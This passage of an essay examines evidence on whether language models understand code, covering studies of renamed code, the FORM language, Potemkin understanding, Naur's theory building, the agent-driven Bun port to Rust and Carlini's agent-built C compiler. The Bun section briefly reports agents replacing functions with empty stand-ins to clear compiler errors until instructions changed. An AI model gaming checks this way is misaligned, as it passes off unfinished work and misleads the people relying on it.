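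The researchers then looked for the same pattern in agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software faults. Agents that took more reading and analysing steps were more likely to fail. The correlation with success was −0.200, compared with −0.159 for the number of lines edited. Both correlations are weak. When squared, they show that reading and analysing steps account for 4% of the variation in success, and lines edited for about 2.5%.

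Agents probably read more code on the tasks they fail because difficult faults require more reading and also cause more failures. When the researchers allowed for differences between the models, the best single predictor of failure was the total amount of text an agent wrote while using its tools. The agents seem to have done more of almost everything on the tasks they failed, so these records can't establish that understanding was the main obstacle.

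### Merging two classes

Balepur and colleagues therefore designed the task of merging two classes, which depends on recognising equivalent code. The agent has to move the shared logic into a third class and leave only the real differences behind. Suppose two libraries calculate fees in cents, and we ignore books returned within three days:

| City library | County library |
|---|---|
| `late = days - 3` | `x = days * 20` |
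| `cents = late * 20` | `y = x - 60` |
| `total = cents + 10` | `total = y + 15` |

For a book five days late, the city library charges 50 cents and the county library 55. The first two lines look different in the two classes, but both versions give 40 cents because (days − 3) × 20 always equals days × 20 − 60. Only the last line does something different, because the libraries add different handling charges. A good solution moves the first two steps into shared code and leaves each library with one line.

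Each class in the study had 5 to 200 lines of random arithmetic that used no library. The researchers disguised the shared logic by renaming variables, reordering lines, splitting or joining steps, multiplying out brackets, and swapping the terms of a sum. An agent passed if both classes still gave the right results and neither kept more lines of its own than there were real differences between them.

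As accuracy fell on the larger classes, the agents wrote far more text analysing the code. They still preserved the classes' behaviour in over 90% of cases. Most failures came from leaving too many lines in the separate classes. For example, an agent could leave all three lines in each library's class, and every fee would still be correct, but the agent would have failed to remove the repetition.

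When the researchers removed one disguise at a time, keeping the original variable names helped all six agents most, so they suspect the agents rely too heavily on names. They may be right, but names also help a reader decide which lines to compare. Two classes of 50 lines each have 2,500 possible pairs of lines, and matching names show which pairs are worth comparing, so renaming makes the search harder even for someone who understands every line.

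Another result suggests that much of the difficulty was in searching the code. When the researchers told the agents that the classes differed in exactly one line, accuracy was much higher. The agents may have been able to recognise the shared logic but stopped looking too soon because they hadn't been told how much there was to find. The result is bad either way for a programmer who has to maintain the code, but stopping too soon is a different weakness from being unable to tell that two lines do the same thing.

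Some agents had access to shared folders where other runs had left files, so they might have copied from one another. The researchers repeated part of the study in closed environments and found the same trends.

### People and misleading names

If a model makes mistakes when someone changes the names in a program, one reply is that people do too. Programmers learn to choose good names because readers depend on them. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* tests the comparison with results from 50 computer science undergraduates, who predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each function came in five versions: the original, one with uninformative names, one with misleading names, one with its steps broken up and rearranged behind extra control logic, and one with both rearranged steps and uninformative names.

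The study gave the same functions to seven small language models. These are the percentages of correct answers for the students, grouped by the experience they reported, and for the two best models:

| Reader | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Rearranged steps | Rearranged and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
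| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |

Misleading names lowered the scores of both models and of beginner and intermediate students. Even with the misleading names, the better model outscored those students. It would be odd to call its mistakes proof that it understands nothing unless we said the same about the students.

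The experts did *better* with misleading names. Perhaps an obviously wrong name made them stop trusting names and read the code. None of the models showed the same improvement. But these "experts" were undergraduates, and with only 50 students split into three groups, the improvement could be partly chance. The models' scores also combine many prompts, some of which limited how much a model could reason before answering, so the human and model scores are only roughly comparable.

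The study also checked whether people and models had trouble with the same tasks. For the four models trained to reason before answering, the correlation with the students' scores was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from no relationship. The reasoning models had trouble with some of the same tasks as people, but this doesn't mean they read code in the same way, because a person and a model can get a long calculation wrong for different reasons.

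The reply that people make such errors too seems partly right. Names are useful evidence, and a reader who uses them will sometimes be misled. But it matters more whether the reader gives up the name when the code contradicts it. Someone who reads `refund = max(0, pages - 3) * 0.20` can reasonably guess at first that it calculates refunds. If she is then told that the input is 5 and still can't work out 0.40, the name is no longer much of an excuse. This comparison covered only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 behave more like the experts. How much a single mistake should count against any of them is a separate question.

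### Familiar programs and an unfamiliar language

A model can also answer correctly because it has seen a program before. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which 43% to 57% of the outputs from two code models contained memorised material. Changing the code helps reveal whether a model is relying on memory, though it may have seen the changed version too.

Ahmed and colleagues could check this because they had access to the training data of one of their models. They searched it for the exact conditions in their test programs and found that familiarity helped a great deal but couldn't fully explain the model's success. When both the original and the altered condition appeared in the training data, the model restored both signs 84.9% of the time. When neither appeared, as in 55% of cases, it still did so 53.1% of the time.

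FORM, a rarely used programming language, offers a stronger test. Particle physicists have used it since the 1980s to manipulate very long algebraic formulas. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested language models on FORM, with one attempt per task. The models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the results don't cover the main commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

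Without documentation, no model wrote a program that ran for any of the 100 tasks in one set. The four models tested without documentation on 44 exercises adapted from a FORM tutorial also failed completely. This is weak evidence about whether they understood programming, since a skilled human programmer who had never seen FORM would fail too.

However, the three strongest models had some success without documentation on another set of 32 problems, which were closer to ordinary symbolic programming. FORM itself could check the answers to 22 of these, and the models solved 7, 8 and 9 of them. They can't have produced correct FORM code without any exposure to the language, so their training data presumably contained some FORM.

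Chargeishvili then gave the models the first 6,000 characters (about two or three pages) of a guide to FORM's syntax. With this help, the largest models did well on 664 fully specified calculations. GLM-5.2 produced exactly the right output for 75.5% of them. It had probably seen very little FORM before, so this result is much better evidence of functional understanding than a high score on familiar Python exercises. The model could apply what it knew about algebra and programming under rules it had just read.

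On more open tasks, many programs ran but did not do what they were supposed to. A newer version, GLM-5.3, wrote programs that ran for 65% of the 100 tasks. But on the 89 tasks where FORM could compare the results with a reference answer, only 5.6% matched. That figure probably understates the model's ability, because some of the instructions were vague enough to allow other reasonable answers. On the tutorial exercises, which were clearer, only 8 of the 24 GLM-5.3 programs that ran gave the right result.

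Chargeishvili also trained a much smaller model on 4,633 examples, most of them FORM programs that he had checked by running them. It got 97.7% of the 664 calculations right without any documentation. The examples came from a process like the one that produced some of the tests, so the model may also have learned patterns specific to that process.

One of the small model's mistakes shows the reverse case, in which code looks the same as in other languages but does something different. Asked for a sum of powers, the model wrote a loop that set `E` to `E + x^i` for each `i` from 1 to 5. In most programming languages, this loop would compute x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵. In FORM, each step replaces the previous total unless the programmer puts a `.sort` command between the steps. The program ran without an error and returned x⁵.

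## Explaining a concept and failing to use it

A programmer who leaves out the `.sort` in that loop may still be able to recite FORM's rule about it. Language models can also state a rule and then break it, even when the rule is very simple. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then supplied words that didn't rhyme for a poem in that scheme, and seemed to recognise the mistake when the researchers asked about it.

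The example comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025). They named the problem after Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. They argue that it undermines the common practice of testing models with exams written for people.

### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can't check every way a student might use a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a few questions are usually enough to test understanding, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

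Programming students have regular misunderstandings too. Python's `range(n)` produces n whole numbers starting from 0, but *McMining* (2025), a paper on finding misconceptions in students' code, describes a common belief that it runs from 1 to n. Suppose that students only ever read `range(3)` in one of the first three ways below, and that a teacher asks them what the first number is and how many numbers there are:

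| Reading of `range(3)` | Numbers | First number | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Starts at 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Includes the 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Counts in twos | 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 3 |

Only students with the correct interpretation will get both answers right. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of examples such that any person who marks all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation.

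No student in this story thinks that `range` counts in twos. A model that interpreted it that way would pass the exam but get almost every longer range wrong. It would have potemkin understanding, because its interpretation would match f* on the whole keystone but differ elsewhere. So an exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

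### Definitions and uses

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, but none from programming. They used a correct definition as the keystone because we trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept and then tried to use it by classifying an example as fitting the concept or not, writing an example under extra constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples that the models classified, and psychologists judged the answers about biases.

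The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. These are their failure rates on concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row has two figures because the researchers doubled the error rate for that task. A model that guesses will get half the examples wrong, so a doubled rate of 1 means guessing.

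The results varied widely between subjects. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to write a game-theory example, while Claude 3.5 never failed to write one for a psychological bias. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so each of these results is based on about ten answers. Some failures may also have come from the extra constraints, since a model might understand a game-theory concept but break the rule that every number in its example had to be different.

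In another experiment, the researchers asked models for examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked the same models in a separate query whether each one fitted the concept. On average across the models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count any such disagreement as a failure, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. The rate was about 31%, which they call a lower bound because a model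 may also approve its own wrong answers. But some answers contained subtle errors that the model had inserted on request, so part of this rate may measure how well models proofread.

### Explanations, programs and test cases

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, made a similar comparison for programming. They took 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest website, and gave models three jobs for each:

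- explain in words how to solve the problem
- write a program that solves it
- write test inputs that would expose faulty programs

OpenAI's o3-mini graded the explanations against official ones. A program had to pass every official test on the first attempt. A set of test inputs counted only if it caught all the faulty programs people had submitted.

The models scored up to 20 percentage points higher on explanations than on programs. The gap was widest on problems of medium difficulty. This resembles the Potemkin result, but the grading could account for part of the gap. Someone who explains the librarian's fee line as "20 cents for each day after the third" has given a good explanation. If she then forgets the `max`, her program will fail the test for a book two days late.

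Zhang and colleagues also gave the models an explanation to read before they wrote the program. The official explanations helped much more than the models' own, which helped very little. So the models' explanations often lacked something important, and failing to follow them was only part of the problem. But even with the official explanation, the models still failed many difficult problems.

Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, did the same with 19 models and 83 contest problems. These are some of the percentages of problems solved:

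| Model | No explanation | Its own explanation | An expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |

Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the failures that remain in the last column to implementation, because the model already had a correct plan. That seems broadly right, but DeepSeek-R1 solved two more problems with its own explanations than with the experts', so an expert's plan may not always be the easiest for a model to use.

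### Models from 2026

Neither programming study included models released in 2026, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) did. It adapts the Potemkin test to ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* adds five tasks: writing a Python program that carries out the rule (the "definition"), classifying pairs, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a finished grid.

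Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tasks 1% to 8% of the time. They often contradicted a rule they had programmed correctly.

Some of this drop comes from requiring five successes. A solver with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time. Chance also affected which puzzles a model passed. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Each task began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again, usually at a low reasoning setting. Members of the team checked that people could solve the new puzzles, but nobody measured how people did on the five extra tasks.

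On very simple programs, the newest models show no such gap. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) tested models on 60 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about what short Python programs do, based on 30 known misconceptions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 60 right. Given a student's wrong answer, they correctly described the misconception behind it in their own words 86.7% and 91.7% of the time, respectively. Another Claude model wrote the questions, which are at the level of a first programming course, so the results are weak evidence about harder concepts.

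### People misapply rules too

Mancoridis and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o's combination of answers about rhyme was "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". A critic on the forum LessWrong replied in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The critic also pointed out that the study didn't give the same tests to people for comparison.

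Both objections seem right, but the critic understated the failure rates by halving all three, when the researchers had doubled only the one for classification. If people can recite definitions without understanding them, then a definition is not a keystone even for people. The researchers partly anticipated this by also requiring correct answers to some classification questions, but with that requirement the models were only modestly more reliable on further questions. Even the critic guessed that people would fail less often than the models did.

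*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related double standard, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation": judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. An example would be excusing a programmer's mistake as a slip but taking the same mistake by a model as proof that the model never understood.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The paper describes an experiment in which people seemed better than models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

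A model that needs more time to work through a long program may still understand it, but needing more time is a weak defense for a model that explains how a rhyme should go and then fails to rhyme two words.

### Which mistakes count against understanding?

Suppose three readers have all correctly described the fee line as giving three free days and charging 0.20 for each day after that. They then work out some fees from the code:

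| Reader | Five days | Six days | Two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Thinks `max` keeps the smaller number | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Follows no single rule | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

The answers from the reader in the last row are stronger evidence against understanding than those from the reader who is wrong about `max`, even though he got two fees right and she got none. Her answers all follow from one reading of the line, so correcting her belief about `max` would fix them all. No single reading gives all three of his answers, because he charged for all six days in one case and subtracted three in the others.

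What most language models write depends partly on chance, so a tester should first ask the same question several times. A model that answers inconsistently may still have the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still made mistakes because memorised answers interfered with it. Inconsistency counts most against understanding when the task is short, the model has room to work it out, and it still makes the mistake after seeing its own correct explanation.

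Mistakes caused by a program's appearance also count against understanding, such as when a model changes its answer because someone renamed a variable. Mistakes that look human are only weak evidence of human-like understanding, because models can imitate them. When Yeltekin and Bauer told models to answer as a student with a particular misconception would, Opus 5 chose that student's wrong answer 96.7% of the time.

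Zhang and colleagues also found that models' faulty programs tended to pass and fail the same tests as each other, while people's faulty programs were more varied. The similarity between most pairs of model programs was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical results. But two programs can score 0.8 without failing any of the same tests. If there are 20 tests and each program fails a different one, they agree on 18 tests and disagree on 2, which gives a similarity of (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.8. We would also expect a large group of people to make more varied mistakes than a few models. If models do share their mistakes, their errors are more like a common misconception than like the incoherence that Mancoridis and colleagues describe.

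### Where the mistakes come from

Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, argues that human and machine coding errors have different causes even when they look alike. People make mistakes because of tiredness, limited memory, biases, gaps in knowledge or pressure from managers. Models make them because they predict likely text from patterns in their training data. He describes models as having "competence without comprehension", a phrase he borrows from Daniel Dennett.

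Chacón Sartori imagines a data-preparation script that replaces every `cout`, the usual C++ instruction for printing text, with Python's `print`. A model trained on the result would keep writing faulty C++. This is a fair example of an error caused by data, but a student whose textbooks all had the same misprint would write `print` too. The student and the model might differ once the code failed to compile. Chacón Sartori thinks a person can notice the mistake and reconsider, while a model depends on people to define what counts as a failure.

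Coding agents make this contrast less clear, because they can read the compiler's error message and change the code. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that agents can correct some mistakes, but he cites evidence that they tend to persist in early ones. He would also say that people built the compiler and told the agent that its code should compile. That is true, but human programmers also usually get their standard of success from someone else.

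His distinction helps in deciding how to check code, since a tired programmer and a badly trained model need different safeguards, but it doesn't establish that models lack functional understanding. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers by a general method people don't use. They would call it competent at addition, unlike a model that had memorised a huge table of sums. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating the unfamiliar method as a sign of incompetence.

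### Weighing the results

Van Duijn and colleagues note that a single test result doesn't prove or disprove an ability. But some results should change our minds more than others, and a likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change them. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a coding system either models how programs execute or imitates code it has seen. The probabilities below are invented to show the method:

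| Result | If it models execution | If it imitates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a familiar task | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Fails a familiar task | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Passes an altered task | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Fails an altered task | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

Passing the familiar task is only weak evidence that the system models execution, because an imitator would often pass it too. Passing the altered task is much stronger evidence. If the results are independent under each hypothesis, we can multiply the likelihood ratios, so passing both gives 1.5 × 8 = 12. Someone who began with even odds that the system models execution should now put them at 12 to 1, or about 92%. Someone who began at 1 to 20 should move to 12 to 20, or 37.5%.

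If a system passes the familiar task but fails the altered one, the combined result is 1.5 × 0.22, or about one third, which is 3 to 1 in favour of imitation. The Potemkin experiments found a similar combination, in which models defined a concept correctly (the familiar task) but failed to use it (the altered one).

The ratio of 12 assumes that the two results are independent. Out of 100 imitators, 60 would pass the familiar task and 10 would pass the altered one, so 6 would pass both if the results are independent. But the 10 that pass the altered task may be the best imitators and all pass the familiar one too, in which case 10 would pass both. Since 72 out of 100 systems that model execution would pass both, the ratio would fall from 72 / 6 = 12 to 72 / 10 = 7.2. For the same reason, passing ten renamed copies of one program is much weaker evidence than passing ten different programs.

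The method also shows why a human baseline would help. The models in the Potemkin study got 40% of their edits wrong. Suppose someone who doesn't understand a concept gets half of such edits wrong. Each wrong edit is then 10 to 1 evidence against understanding if people who do understand the concept get 5% wrong, but only 1.25 to 1 if they get 40% wrong. These human error rates are invented too, and without a baseline we don't know whether 5% or 40% is closer to the truth.

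No baseline would help us test Searle's hypothesis. He supposes that the room answers exactly as a native speaker would, although nobody in it understands Chinese. The equivalent for code is two systems that behave identically, only one of which understands in his sense. If one has a 0.8 chance of passing the altered task, so does the other, and the likelihood ratio is 1 for both a pass (0.8 / 0.8) and a failure (0.2 / 0.2). No number of test results would therefore change the odds that a system understands.

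This follows from how Searle set up the comparison. Bender and Koller had a different hypothesis, that a system without meanings will eventually behave in a way that reveals the lack, and the altered task can count for or against it. The starting odds for Searle's own hypothesis have to come from something other than behaviour, which is what the other minds reply relies on. They could come from whether a system is built as we are, but how much that should count depends on which features of a brain produce understanding, and nobody yet knows that.

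## Naur's two teams and the programs that agents now build

Most of the experiments so far used short programs that nobody had to maintain. Useful programs last for years, and people keep asking for changes to them. For this reason, Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers mainly produce their own knowledge of the program, which he called a theory, rather than the program itself. If he was right, an agent could write good code without building that knowledge, which is the most important part of the job.

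### The compiler and the second team

Naur's main example is a compiler, which translates the code people write into machine instructions. A team he calls group A had built one that worked very well. Another team, group B, needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to start from group A's. Group A agreed to supply the annotated program text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

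Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, the plans made no use of facilities that the compiler already had, even though the documentation covered them at length. Group B proposed patches instead, which would have ruined the compiler's simple and powerful structure. Group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

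With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A found that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and found its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any extra documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

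These are anecdotes, and Naur got some of his material from other people. Group B may simply have been in a hurry. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics suggests that group B had all the information but didn't know which parts of it mattered. If so, better documentation might have helped by showing where a new feature should go.

### Ryle's idea of a theory

Naur took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On Ryle's account, people act intelligently when they do something well, such as fishing or telling jokes, and can correct their own mistakes. Someone who has a theory can also explain what they are doing, answer questions about it and argue about it.

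Naur repeated Ryle's argument that acting intelligently can't just mean following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so they would need more rules for following the first ones, and so on forever. A theory is also more than a set of general laws. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics can recognise that the same law applies to a pendulum and a planet. Naur thought nobody could state criteria for such similarities, just as nobody could for the similarity between two faces or two tunes, so nobody could write down a whole theory as rules.

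According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that its documentation cannot fully supply. For the librarian's fee line, they would be:

1. Relate the program to the world. The programmer can say that the 3 stands for the closed days, and can point to the part of the code that deals with any relevant fact about the library.
2. Justify each part. The programmer can say why the `max` is there, and why the line subtracts a fixed number instead of counting closed days on a calendar.
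3. Modify the program well. The programmer can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does.

The third ability takes more than producing correct results. Suppose the library opens for one extra day a week. Either of these lines would charge the right fee for any whole number of days:

`fee = max(0, days - 2) * 0.20`

`fee = max(0, days - 3) * 0.20 + (0.20 if days > 2 else 0)`

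Only the first line has a single number for the closed days. If the library later opens for yet another day, someone maintaining the second line may change its 3 to a 2 and think the job is done. A book two days late would then cost nothing, when it should cost 0.20. Naur observed that a programmer can often make a change in many correct ways, some of which fit the program's theory while others are only patches. A test of the fees could not have distinguished these two lines when they were written.

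Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep producing useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently when it needs to change. New programmers keep a program alive by working closely with the old ones, much as people learn an instrument with a teacher. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone, and recommended that a new team discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. But he also made the weaker claim that an attempt at revival would be costly and might lead to a different theory from the original, which allows that a new team could end up with a theory of some kind.

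### Gauer, Burke and Goedecke

Several programmers have since asked whether a language model could have a theory in this sense. Dave Gauer (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that it could not. He quotes Ryle, who compares a theory to a farmer's path. Building the theory is like digging and hauling gravel to make the path, and explaining the finished theory is like strolling along it. Language models learn from texts that people wrote after they had built their theories. Gauer concludes that a model cannot get the theory from those texts, and that it only appears to be able to explain a program.

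Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from how models work. A session with a coding agent doesn't normally change the model's weights. Anything the agent remembers is text that the harness puts back into its context. If Naur is right that a theory exists in the programmer's mind and not in text, the model can't learn it, and the programmer has to hold it.

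Burke contrasts Naur with the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who thought that well-written prose could convey the theory of a program. Knuth's "literate programming" combines code with an essay that explains it. Burke has built a programming environment based on this idea. It keeps explanations, code and tests in one file for people and agents to read. He has not yet tested whether agents work better with it.

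Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, agrees with Naur that programming is theory building but thinks that agents build theories too. In their logs, agents guess how a system works, test the guess, and revise it. Goedecke often races one or more agents to find a fault, and sometimes they find it first. He refuses to believe that anyone could debug a million lines of code without a theory of them.

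The logs alone are weak evidence, since a model trained on programmers' writing could produce sentences that sound like hypotheses. The stronger evidence is that the agent then runs a test that could prove it wrong, and sometimes finds the fault. Goedecke also accepts that an agent might be matching the code to similar programs in its training data, or forming a theory that is good enough for one change but not for many successive changes. In his experience, agents do well with common kinds of program, and he finds it plausible that they struggle with unusual ones.

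His main worry is that an agent loses whatever theory it built when a session ends, and has to start again from the code and documentation in the next one. He thinks the next big improvement may come from longer sessions or from agents that can change their own weights.

### Documents or machines?

Naur would probably have agreed with Gauer, because he wrote that the theory of a program is "inextricably bound to human beings", but his arguments don't establish this. In his compiler case, Group B's members were human, and they failed to get the theory from a full set of documents. Naur thought newcomers could get it by working alongside people who already had it. The case is therefore evidence that reading documents is not enough to learn a program's theory, and this applies to people as much as to machines.

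Gauer is right that language models learn from finished texts during training. But a coding agent can also run the program, detect when it fails, and get feedback from a programmer that its change doesn't fit the design. This is close to the education that Naur recommended, and it involves some of the digging that Ryle described.

Naur's argument about rules does not exclude machines just because computers follow rules. The rules he had in mind were criteria that someone could state, such as a list of conditions under which two requests count as similar, whereas a neural network follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Faces were one of his examples of similarity that nobody can reduce to criteria, yet phones now recognise their owners' faces using networks for which no programmer wrote such criteria. This doesn't show that a language model can recognise the similarities that matter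 in a library, only that the lack of stated criteria is no barrier in principle.

Gauer also says that appearing to have a theory is not the same as having one, which is a good reason to distrust a few fluent answers. But Naur, following Ryle, describes a theory by what its owner can do. If a system could explain, justify and modify a program well through years of changes, someone who still denied that it had a theory would need a further condition, perhaps Searle's, that the program must mean something to the system. Goedecke has some sympathy for that position but doesn't care, as long as the agent tests its hypotheses and answers his questions correctly.

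Naur's argument doesn't rule out that a machine could understand a program, but it creates a problem for how people use agents today. An agent in a new session is in group B's position. It has the code and the notes of whoever worked on it last, but often nobody from group A to review its plans.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Two large projects from 2026 show how far agents can get in that position. One involves Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in a language called Zig. By 2026, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and it kept having memory bugs. Sometimes it used memory it had already freed, freed the same memory twice, or failed to free memory it no longer needed. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before a program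 can run.

Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents running Anthropic's Claude translated all of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May. This would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product, but others can check some of what he says. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggested that it was running the new Bun.

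Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory had to last, which Rust code often has to state but the Zig code left implicit. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. At the busiest times, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

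None of the first full draft worked. After the agents reorganised the code, the Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed before turning to the failing tests. At one point they tried to remove errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed their instructions.

The agents had the Zig code, which specified what Bun should do in every case, including undocumented ones. They also had a suite of more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run against either version of Bun. Sumner says that the team did not skip or delete any of them.

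### Why a port doesn't need the reasons

An agent could translate the late-fee line into another programming language and copy the 3 without knowing about the closed days. A port is supposed to keep the program's behaviour the same, so the reason for the 3 would not matter until the opening hours changed.

A translator does have to understand that behaviour, and similar text can be misleading. Suppose the new line in Rust is

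`fee = max(0, days - 3) as f64 * 0.20`

and `days` is a 32-bit number of a type that cannot be negative. For a book two days late, an ordinary release version of the program would turn 2 − 3 into 4,294,967,295, and the fee would come to 858,993,459.00. Anyone who tested the line on a book five days late would get the correct 0.40.

Sumner knows of 19 faults that the port introduced, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, both languages let a programmer check that a condition is true. Bun's Zig code always ran whatever was inside the check, but the Rust version of the check disappears when the program is built for release. One check also added a file to a list, so the released version stopped adding the file.

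Another fault came from a placeholder value. The Zig code had set the size of a storage block at 2,048, but an agent wrote 64 in the Rust version, with a comment saying that this was temporary until a later stage of the work. The agent had recorded the problem correctly, but nobody acted on the comment, and the value was still 64 after the port. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

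The agents also caught faults that required them to follow what the program would do over time. In one case, new code passed memory to a library and then released it while the library still needed it. A reviewing agent explained that the library would keep using the released memory and then release it a second time. The code had compiled without errors, and the reviewer had seen only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. This is good evidence that the reviewer had a functional understanding of how the program would behave.

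But the port provides little evidence about whether agents can have a theory of a program, because Bun was not dead in Naur's sense. Sumner had written the original, checked the agents' work, and deliberately kept the old structure. He says anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code, so the team could keep the theory it already had.

### A compiler written by agents

In the other project, the agents had no existing program to translate. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he set 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections he tried.

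The agents had no internet access, but programmers have been writing C compilers for decades, and the model's training data presumably covered many of them. Carlini also collected good test suites and gave the agents access to GCC, an established C compiler. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, his test program compiled most of its files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault involved the files from the new compiler. So the agents could check almost any piece of their work, and they didn't need anyone to explain what a C compiler was for.

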